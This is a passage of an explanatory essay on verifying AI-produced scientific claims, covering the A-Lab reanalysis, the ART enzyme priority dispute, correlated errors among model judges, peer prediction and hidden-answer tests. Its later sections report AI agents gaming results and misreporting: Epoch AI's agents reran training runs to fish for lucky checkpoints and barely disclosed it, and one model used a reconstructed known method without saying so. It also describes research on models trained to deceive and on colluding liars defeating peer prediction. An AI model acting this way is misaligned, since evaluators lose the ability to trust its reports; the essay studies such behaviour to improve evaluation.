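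X-rays that pass through a crystalline powder scatter most strongly at certain angles, which produces a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which elements occupy which positions. This makes one kind of mistake easy. Suppose a compound contains equal amounts of two metals, A and B. In an *ordered* crystal, the metals alternate in a fixed pattern. In a *disordered* one, A or B occupies each of the same positions at random. Both crystals have nearly the same main peaks, but the ordered crystal also has some weaker ones. In a simple alternating structure, the relative height of the extra peaks is roughly:

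extra peak / main peak = ((*f*_A − *f*_B) / (*f*_A + *f*_B))²

Here *f* is how strongly an atom scatters X-rays, which is roughly proportional to its number of electrons. For magnesium (12 electrons) and nickel (28), the extra peaks are about 16% as high as the main ones. If they are missing, the crystal is probably disordered. For manganese (25) and nickel, they are only 0.3% as high and would probably be indistinguishable from noise, so the X-ray pattern could not show whether the crystal was ordered. A neutron experiment could show this, because manganese and nickel scatter neutrons very differently.

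The A-Lab's software used X-ray patterns calculated from predicted structures, because compounds that had never been made had no measured patterns. The predicted structures were ordered, with one element in each position. If the powder was actually a known disordered compound, its main peaks could still match the calculated pattern, and the software could report it as a new material.

The stability calculations made this more likely because they were for absolute zero, while the A-Lab used hot furnaces, and heat favours disorder. Mixing equal amounts of two metals at random lowers the free energy by *RT* ln 2 per mole of mixed atoms, where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. This reduction is zero at absolute zero and about 6.9 kilojoules per mole at 1,200 kelvin. A compound predicted to be ordered may therefore come out of the furnace disordered.

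Chemists who make and analyse such solids were best placed to check. Leeman and colleagues, including Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, published a reanalysis in *PRX Energy* in March 2024. They examined 43 products, two more than the headline figure, and concluded that none was a new material. About two-thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In other cases the calculated pattern fitted the data poorly, or chemists had already reported the compound.

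Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could have analysed the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which planned and carried out many syntheses with little help, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty in the paper's title. The critics could not prove that every product was disordered, but it was up to the A-Lab team to show that the metals were ordered, and matching the main peaks could not show that.

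### What did 950 agents find in a virus?

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic's scientists asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems containing *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how the search worked. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents gathered about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases,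 scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

The finding came from a side investigation. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see repeats "by eye". It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a repeated stretch of DNA, and it occurs in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

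Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team already knew about it. He said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished *New York Times* story. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) adds that the team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing and had known about the repeats for more than a year.

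Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of ART. In October Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

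### Taking the four questions separately

The repeats appear to be real, since two groups say they found them independently and anyone with the virus's DNA sequence can count them. Laboratory tests showed that the virus copies them into distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something. But Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes. When Anthropic last updated its announcement, on October 28, it still described the function as unknown.

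The comparison with CRISPR therefore rests on the layout of the DNA. That similarity is worth taking seriously, because CRISPR also began as an unexplained pattern. But after reporting its repeats in 1987, biologists took until 2012 to show that they could program the system to cut chosen DNA. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does.

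ART may be new to the published literature, though biologists already knew about the reverse transcriptase. ART was probably not new to every specialist. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told *The New York Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." The agent's literature search could not have found unpublished work. Mestre's team could support its claim by showing dated drafts to a neutral biologist, who could compare them with Anthropic's report without making them public.

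Anthropic's own report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says the session records show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA. It also traces this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent did not need a person to point out the pattern, but weaker evidence about why it was looking there, since training can influence which enzymes a model focuses on.

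People also contributed more than the announcement implied. It said the scientists' involvement was limited to the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report says the search ran without human intervention, but that in a second phase the authors "directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Choosing reverse transcriptases also took skill, because these enzymes had already led biologists to other useful systems. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

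Repeating the search with a version of Claude trained before the Copenhagen team began sharing its work could test for a leak. If that version also found ART, Mestre's conversations could not have supplied the answer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might be less capable.

If there was no leak, the dispute over priority makes Claude look more capable in one respect. Specialists had noticed the same repeats and considered them worth years of study, which gives Anthropic a human comparison it had not planned. Researchers can also set up such comparisons deliberately, using questions whose answers appear only in an unpublished study.

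One success in 949 sessions is too little evidence to judge reliability. An evaluator would want to know how many of the other 18 reports described something real and new, how often repeated searches find ART, and how the agents do on a different family of enzymes. If only one report in 19 is worth following up, the system could still be very useful to a laboratory that can check them all, but it would be much less useful to a biologist who has time to check only one.

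### Checking is slower and earns less credit

The A-Lab team reported 41 materials after 17 days of work, and the published reanalysis followed about three months later. The review of the *E. coli* predictions appeared 20 months after the original paper. That was still faster than identifying an unknown protein from scratch, which de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues say usually takes years.

The gap grows as claims become easier to make. Kim and colleagues also ran DeepECtransformer on 128 million protein sequences from about 70,600 genomes. If a specialist could review each prediction in ten minutes, checking them all would take more than 10,000 years of full-time work. According to *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning*, people have rigorously reviewed less than 0.3% of the 253 million protein sequences in UniProt. Unchecked mistakes can also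 spread, because new software learns from the labels that old software produced. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues note that standard methods have mislabelled up to 80% of the members of some enzyme families.

Researchers have little reason to check these claims. The two original papers appeared in *Nature Communications* and *Nature*, and the reanalyses in smaller, more specialised journals. A reviewer may spend a week on a prediction and find only that the answer is uncertain, or that somebody published it years ago. Neither result is likely to make headlines or win a grant. The people who know enough to check could often be making their own discoveries instead.

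A team that works carefully can also lose the credit for a discovery. Mestre's group had known about the repeats for more than a year when Anthropic announced them. Whatever the group's reasons for not publishing, other laboratories may conclude that they should announce a pattern as soon as they see it and work out its function later. That would give specialists more claims to check.

Developers could make their claims much easier to check. Szymanski and colleagues released their X-ray data, so outside chemists could reanalyse the products without making them again. A developer could also pay independent specialists to review a random sample of a system's predictions before publication. Reviewing 100 predictions at ten minutes each would take about two working days. If half of them were wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Such a review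 would have been enough to show that DeepECtransformer's 97% did not apply to the unstudied proteins of *E. coli*.

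## When does agreement between judges count as evidence?

When nobody can check an answer directly, evaluators often ask several judges and trust whatever they agree on. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London used this method to settle whether anyone could read Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylon.

### Four translations in sealed packets

Assyrian scribes wrote Akkadian in cuneiform, using about 700 wedge-shaped signs. By the 1850s Henry Rawlinson, a soldier and diplomat, and Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, said they could read it. They also said many signs had six, seven or eight possible readings, which made some outsiders suspect a hoax. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World's Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved*, one critic pointed out that the signs Hincks read as "Nebuchadnezzar" had 393,216 possible readings.

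Rawlinson was already translating a newly found inscription, an 800-line account of the wars and hunts of King Tiglath-Pileser I written on a clay prism. William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who had taken up Akkadian a few years earlier, offered to translate it separately as a test, so that judges could compare the two versions. Hincks and Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar, joined in. Each man sent a sealed packet, and in May 1857 a panel of six opened them. None of the six considered himself an expert in Semitic languages, the family that includes Akkadian, but they only had to compare English texts. Rawlinson and Talbot had translated the whole inscription. Hincks, who received his copy of it 18 days before the deadline, finished 28 of the 54 sections, and Oppert finished 21.

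The translators disagreed about many details. In an account of a royal hunt, Rawlinson translated one word as wild buffaloes and Hincks as wild elephants, while Talbot left the Akkadian word untranslated and Oppert left a gap. Where Rawlinson read 300 fugitive heretics, Hincks read 300 fugitive female slaves. But in one paragraph the translators named 39 countries in exactly the same way. All four described a campaign against a land that owed tribute to the god Ashur, though they spelled its name Comukha, Qummukh, Kummikhi and Dummukh. Rawlinson and Hincks agreed in hundreds of places. The judges unanimously found a strong correspondence in meaning, and the press treated the matter as settled.

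This was strong evidence against a hoax. If the signs had allowed almost any reading, men working apart would not have chosen the same 39 names. It was weaker evidence against a shared mistake, because the translators had been building on the same findings for years, and one wrong value for a sign could have produced the same wrong name in every version. One of the judges attested that the four translators had not communicated, but in 1854 the British Museum's principal librarian had offered Rawlinson copies of Hincks's private notebooks, and a curator had sent him a 12-page extract, though nobody knows what use he made of it.

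The translators could also skip what they found hard. A note in *Comparative Translations*, the Society's publication of the results, mentions many untranslated lines of difficult construction or uncertain meaning. The comparison therefore favoured the easier passages.

The disagreement over buffaloes and elephants is reassuring, because translators who had copied one another would probably have agreed on the animal. Hincks was right that the word Talbot left untranslated means "elephant". Better evidence came later, when scholars read many other tablets, including one about a great flood, a boat that came to rest on a mountain, and a dove that found nowhere to land.

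### How much is an agreement worth?

Suppose two readers choose among ten possible readings of a word. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong readings. Both are right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Both are wrong 16% of the time, but they pick the same wrong reading in only one-ninth of those cases, or 1.8% of all cases. When they agree, they are right 36 / (36 + 1.8) = 95% of the time.

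Now suppose that 30% of the time both readers simply follow the same dictionary, which is also right 60% of the time. They always agree in those cases, whether the dictionary is right or wrong. Their agreements are now right only 77% of the time:

(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.36) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.378) = 0.432 / 0.564 = 0.77

The number of possible readings matters a great deal if the readers are independent, but much less if they share a source:

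| Possible readings | Agreements that are right, independent readers | Agreements that are right, shared source 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 65% |
| 10 | 95% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 99.96% | 78% |

Agreement on a long, specific answer is convincing only because independent people would rarely invent the same one. If the judges may have taken the answer from the same source, its length and detail add little evidence. As the top row shows, two judges who answer only "correct" or "incorrect" will often agree by chance.

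Adding readers can make unanimity less reliable. If four independent readers agree on one of ten readings, they are almost certainly right. But if all four follow the dictionary 30% of the time, their unanimous answers are right only 69% of the time, compared with 77% for two readers. Four readers working separately agree less often than two, so when four agree, the dictionary is more likely to be the reason.

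A shared source does no harm if it is good. If two readers share a dictionary that is right 95% of the time, they are right in 95% of the cases where they agree. The decipherers of Akkadian had such a source in inscriptions that gave the same text in Old Persian, where Hincks could match the names of known kings. But two readers will agree just as often if their dictionary is bad, so its quality has to be checked some other way.

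### Language models share mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might be expected to have *correlated errors*, meaning mistakes that several models share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public collections of multiple-choice answers. They looked at every pair of models and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

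| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The HELM figures give a rough idea of how much shared errors weaken agreement as evidence. If two models are each right 60% of the time, err independently, and choose among the wrong answers at random, the answers they agree on are right 87% of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, this falls to 79%. It would fall further if they also tended to err on the same questions.

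Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Some of the overlap may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. This could also partly explain why more accurate models shared more errors.

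Shared errors also distort grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were incorrect.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in model judges. They asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once for a written answer. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were to nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

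Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured similarity as the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simple version of the measure that records only whether each answer is right, two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

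Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models also resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not prove that similarity caused the higher marks. Across 130 models, they also found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

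### Nine judges and two votes

Those models are now old, but studies from 2026 found the same problem in newer ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer.

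A formula from survey research converts the average correlation between judges' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, the nine judges are worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

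Some of these "errors" are differences of opinion, because people often disagree about what a sentence implies. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and using one judge from each developer did not help. A model asked to attack an answer might contribute more than a tenth judge would, although that is a different kind of test.

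Correlations between pairs of judges can also miss errors that all the judges make together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two judges' errors are independent. In one such panel, either none or exactly two of the judges are wrong on each question, so all three are never wrong together. In another, either one or all three are wrong on each question, and all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

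*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for shared failures. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard model based on pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a few of them may have faulty answer keys, since the strongest models should find most of the test easy. Even so, an evaluator who knew only the pairwise correlations would have trusted a unanimous panel too much.

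Choosing models from different developers seems an obvious remedy, but it may accomplish little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim:

joint error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 20% of false claims and *r* is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing *r* to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. If *r* stays at 0.36 but each judge accepts only 15% of false claims, it falls to 6.8%. When the researchers paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On a second measure, joint errors rose slightly. For an evaluator, a second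 judge's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

Shared errors are especially concerning in specialist fields, where readers are least able to notice them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four models' mistakes about features of writing systems. The models tended to attribute the same features too often and overlook the same ones, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 between pairs of models.

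*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 settled questions. But it measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so even two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The high correlations are consistent with shared bias but do not establish it, so they are only a modest reason to discount the three similar forecasts about the common cold in 2040.

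Asking one model the same question many times provides even less independence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 attempts at each question. On 77% of hard science questions, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Agreement between attempts still gave some information about whether an answer was right, especially for a smaller, less consistent model.

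### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If judges' errors are independent, the amount they disagree can reveal how accurate they are. Suppose two judges label translations as sound or faulty, and each is right 70% of the time on both kinds. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. An evaluator who sees 42% disagreement, and knows that the judges are equally accurate, can work backwards to 70%. (The same figure would fit two judges who are right 30% of the time, so the evaluator must also assume that they do better than chance.)

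Real judges differ, and a judge may be better at passing sound translations than at catching faulty ones. This leaves five unknowns: two accuracy rates for each judge, and the share of translations that are faulty. The judges' labels can combine in four ways (both "faulty", both "sound", or one of each in either order), but the four percentages must add up to 100, so the data give only three independent numbers, which is too few to work out all five unknowns.

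Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, found a way around this for medical tests that have no perfect test to compare them with. They proposed giving both tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. The second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its own rate of disease, because the tests' accuracy rates are assumed to stay the same. An evaluator of translations could use two batches, such as news reports and legal documents:

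| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one batch | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two batches | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one batch | 7 | 7 |
| Two judges, three batches | 9 | 7 |

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes the design with three tests and one population. With two tests, there must be two populations with different rates of disease, since otherwise the second population would only repeat the information from the first. Each test must also be equally accurate in both populations. A judge that is good at news but poor at legal language would not meet this requirement.

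The most fragile assumption is *conditional independence*. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that if you already knew whether an animal was infected, knowing one test's result would not help you predict the other's. For judges, it means that when a translation is faulty, one judge passing it does not make the other any likelier to pass it, so correlated errors violate the assumption.

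Shared errors make judges look more accurate than they are. Suppose the two judges who are right 70% of the time rely on the same faulty dictionary for 30% of their decisions. They now disagree only 29.4% of the time, and the calculation puts their accuracy at 82%. If half of the first batch and 20% of the second were faulty, Hui and Walter's method would also put the judges' accuracy at 82%, and it would estimate that 31% of the second batch was faulty. All six equations would fit perfectly, so the data would not reveal the error. Two identical judges would never disagree, so the method would put their accuracy at 100%.

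Researchers can add terms for shared errors, as *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* does for COVID-19 tests in three groups of people. Two extra terms would bring the number of unknowns to nine, equal to the number of equations, but the equations would still have no unique solution because many combinations of accuracy and shared error produce the same counts. Researchers therefore need outside information about how often the tests fail together.

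Kohli tried a related method on the panel of nine models. The method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes and gives more weight to judges that seem reliable. On the main set of sentences it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%). On another set it did slightly better than the majority vote (89.5% against 88.7%).

Gorbett and colleagues offer a more modest estimate that does not require independence. They show two judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody needs to know which claim is false to detect it. If this happens with 6 pairs out of 100, at least 6% of the false claims fooled both judges. The true figure may be higher, because both judges may also accept the false claim and reject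 the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. As with the consistency checks on forecasts, passing this test is therefore much weaker evidence than failing it.

### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

*Peer prediction* rewards people for reports that help predict what others will report, on the theory that someone who knows more can also foresee other people's mistakes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted this method to language models.

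In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, because travelling around the large circle adds one rotation to the three given by the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will give the obvious answer of three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict that another person will say four. An examiner who cannot solve the puzzle could therefore ask two people to answer it and to predict each other's answers, then trust the better predictor.

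People could lie about their answers while predicting honestly, so the version for language models asks only for answers. A separate model, which can be very small, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer it read receives:

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If reading Alice's answer raises the estimated probability of Bob's from 20% to 50%, Alice scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, she scores −0.69. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and averages the scores.

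The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to check the results. Larger models generally scored higher, as expected. The researchers also trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the model computing the scores had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the judge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model has to rely more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

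The method worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. An evaluator in a new specialist field would not know in advance which result to expect.

Participants can also defeat peer prediction by giving the same false answers. In one experiment with four participants, a single liar scored worse than the honest models, but liars scored better once they made up at least half the group. A smaller scoring model resisted this better, though its results were mixed when three of the four lied. The mathematical guarantee applies only when one participant considers lying and everyone else is honest.

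The guarantee concerns only whether participants report what they believe. Models that share a false belief can report it honestly and still help to predict one another's answers. In the circle puzzle, if every other model says three, an answer of three may predict their answers better than a bare "four". Qiu and colleagues point out that a participant also has no incentive to reveal something nobody else knows, because it does not help to predict anyone. Yet this may be what an evaluator hopes to learn from an unusually capable system. Qiu and colleagues propose a large and diverse group as a remedy for both collusion and private knowledge, but describe it as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. Such a group is also harder to assemble if models from different companies share mistakes, as the evidence suggests.

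The choice of scoring model matters too. In another of Qiu and colleagues' tests, scores from a 500-million-parameter model correlated at 0.19 with whether each answer was correct. With a 7-billion-parameter model the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The researchers recommend trying several scoring models on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. Evaluators who use peer prediction to avoid needing an answer key therefore still need a short one, with questions similar enough to the real ones that the chosen model should work on both.

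## Can problems with hidden answers stand in for a baseline?

Peer prediction works best with a short answer key, and an examiner can use the same key more directly by hiding its items among problems nobody has solved. These *planted items* are test cases whose answers the examiner knows but the system or judge under test does not. The examiner uses the results on them to estimate performance on the unsolved problems. Küpers's known good and bad translations would test human raters this way.

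Suppose an archive holds 200 letters in cipher, and a historian has privately solved 20 of them. An AI system proposes a reading of every letter, and its readings match the historian's on 18 of the 20. We can infer that about 90% of the other 180 readings are right only if the 20 letters are about as difficult as the others and the system cannot tell which letters they are. If it could, it might work harder on those 20 or look for the historian's notes.

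The 20 letters are probably easier than the rest, because the historian could solve them. Problems with known answers often have this bias. An examiner can avoid it by choosing letters at random and then paying someone to solve them, however long that takes. The examiner can also write new letters in similar ciphers, but then has to show that the imitations are good enough.

### The Big Dog

Physicists have run an unusually thorough test of this kind on themselves. The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy are used together to look for the gravitational waves that Weber thought he had found. During an observing run that ended in October 2010, five years before the first real detection, the two teams agreed to *blind injections*, in which a few members could secretly add fake signals to the data and record what they had done in a sealed envelope. According to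 *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, only three or four people knew whether a signal had been added, and the envelope might be empty because none had. In that case, the teams would submit their paper as it stood.

Everyone kept working because the envelope might be empty, which would mean the signal had not been planted. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe the choice between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and dismissing the signal as a fake to get some sleep. The uncertainty gave optimists a reason to look for faults and sceptics a reason to continue. One participant, in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, compares the situation to bidding on a $100 million painting that might be a forgery.

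On September 16, 2010, the detectors registered a strong signal that seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists nicknamed it the Big Dog. According to LIGO's account, they spent the next six months doing nearly everything a real discovery would have required. Astronomers used telescopes to search for an afterglow. Analysts calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and they found no fault in the instruments that could explain it. The scientists wrote a paper announcing evidence of a direct detection, an independent committee checked it, and the members voted unanimously that the work was ready to announce. On March 14, 2011, with about 400 people present or watching by video, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

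The analysts found the signal but seemed to have misread it. They described two black holes merging, whereas the fake was supposed to represent a neutron star and a black hole in another part of the sky. The mistakes were in the fake, because the team that planted it had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a sign error at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the right values. An examiner who only checked their answers against the envelope would have blamed the analysts for the other team's mistakes.

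This was one strong signal, so it is little evidence of how often the teams would have noticed a weak one. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, part of a public data archive, lists six blind injections and injection tests from that run, too few to estimate a success rate. The teams also tested their search programs on many simulated signals that were not secret, which is a better way to measure sensitivity. The blind injection mainly tested the people, including whether they would recognise a discovery and agree to publish it.

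The secrecy depended on trust, because the detectors' data recorded every injection and, as LIGO notes, any member willing to break the rules could have found the record. Planting fake signals also gave the scientists one more explanation to rule out. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, they had to check at once that nobody had injected it by accident.

### Inventing a method the models had not seen

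Researchers can't rely on an AI agent to keep a promise not to look up the answer, so they try to use answers it can't find. As in forecasting backtests, these are usually more recent than the model's training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by Epoch AI. The hidden answer was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method from a January 2026 paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

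Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their improvements with SDPO's. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, and without improvements that Epoch AI ruled out, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

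The researchers also read the agents' records and found a problem they could not have seen from the scores alone. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above a typical run, even though the method is no better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

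SDPO is a strong baseline, perhaps too strong for some purposes. Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded, and many human attempts to improve training presumably fail. Comparing the models with ordinary researchers would require giving several people the same equipment and starting point. The test is good evidence that the two models fell well short of one successful paper, but weaker evidence that they did worse than a typical researcher would have.

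Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, developers released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably learned about SDPO, the hidden answer, in training. Astra got the highest score with a method it derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO when it described its work, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Someone who saw only the scores might have credited Astra with more inventiveness than it had shown.

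A leaked problem can still serve as a screen, like any other easy test. Even the models that knew about SDPO did not match the original paper's score, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models evidently had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Unpublished research is another source of hidden answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing time and full access to the web. The papers' authors then graded its work as if reviewing for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

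The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It had proposed approaches much like theirs, then dismissed them after testing on small synthetic or hand-assembled datasets. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same faults.

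Open-ended research has no answer key, so this method depends on the graders, who had spent months on the same questions. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers and tended to reward ideas that resembled theirs. This bias probably does not explain the rejections, because the agent's initial ideas did resemble the graders' own and many of the complaints were about its evidence. AI reviewers that the agent consulted raised many of the same problems, and its self-review never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds.

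Anonymous conference review would avoid this bias but is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A better test might give the authors two new papers on their question, one by the agent and one by other researchers, without telling them which is which.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. One of them has since become public, so it is no longer a safe test for future models. The results will also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

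### Leaked answers and faulty keys

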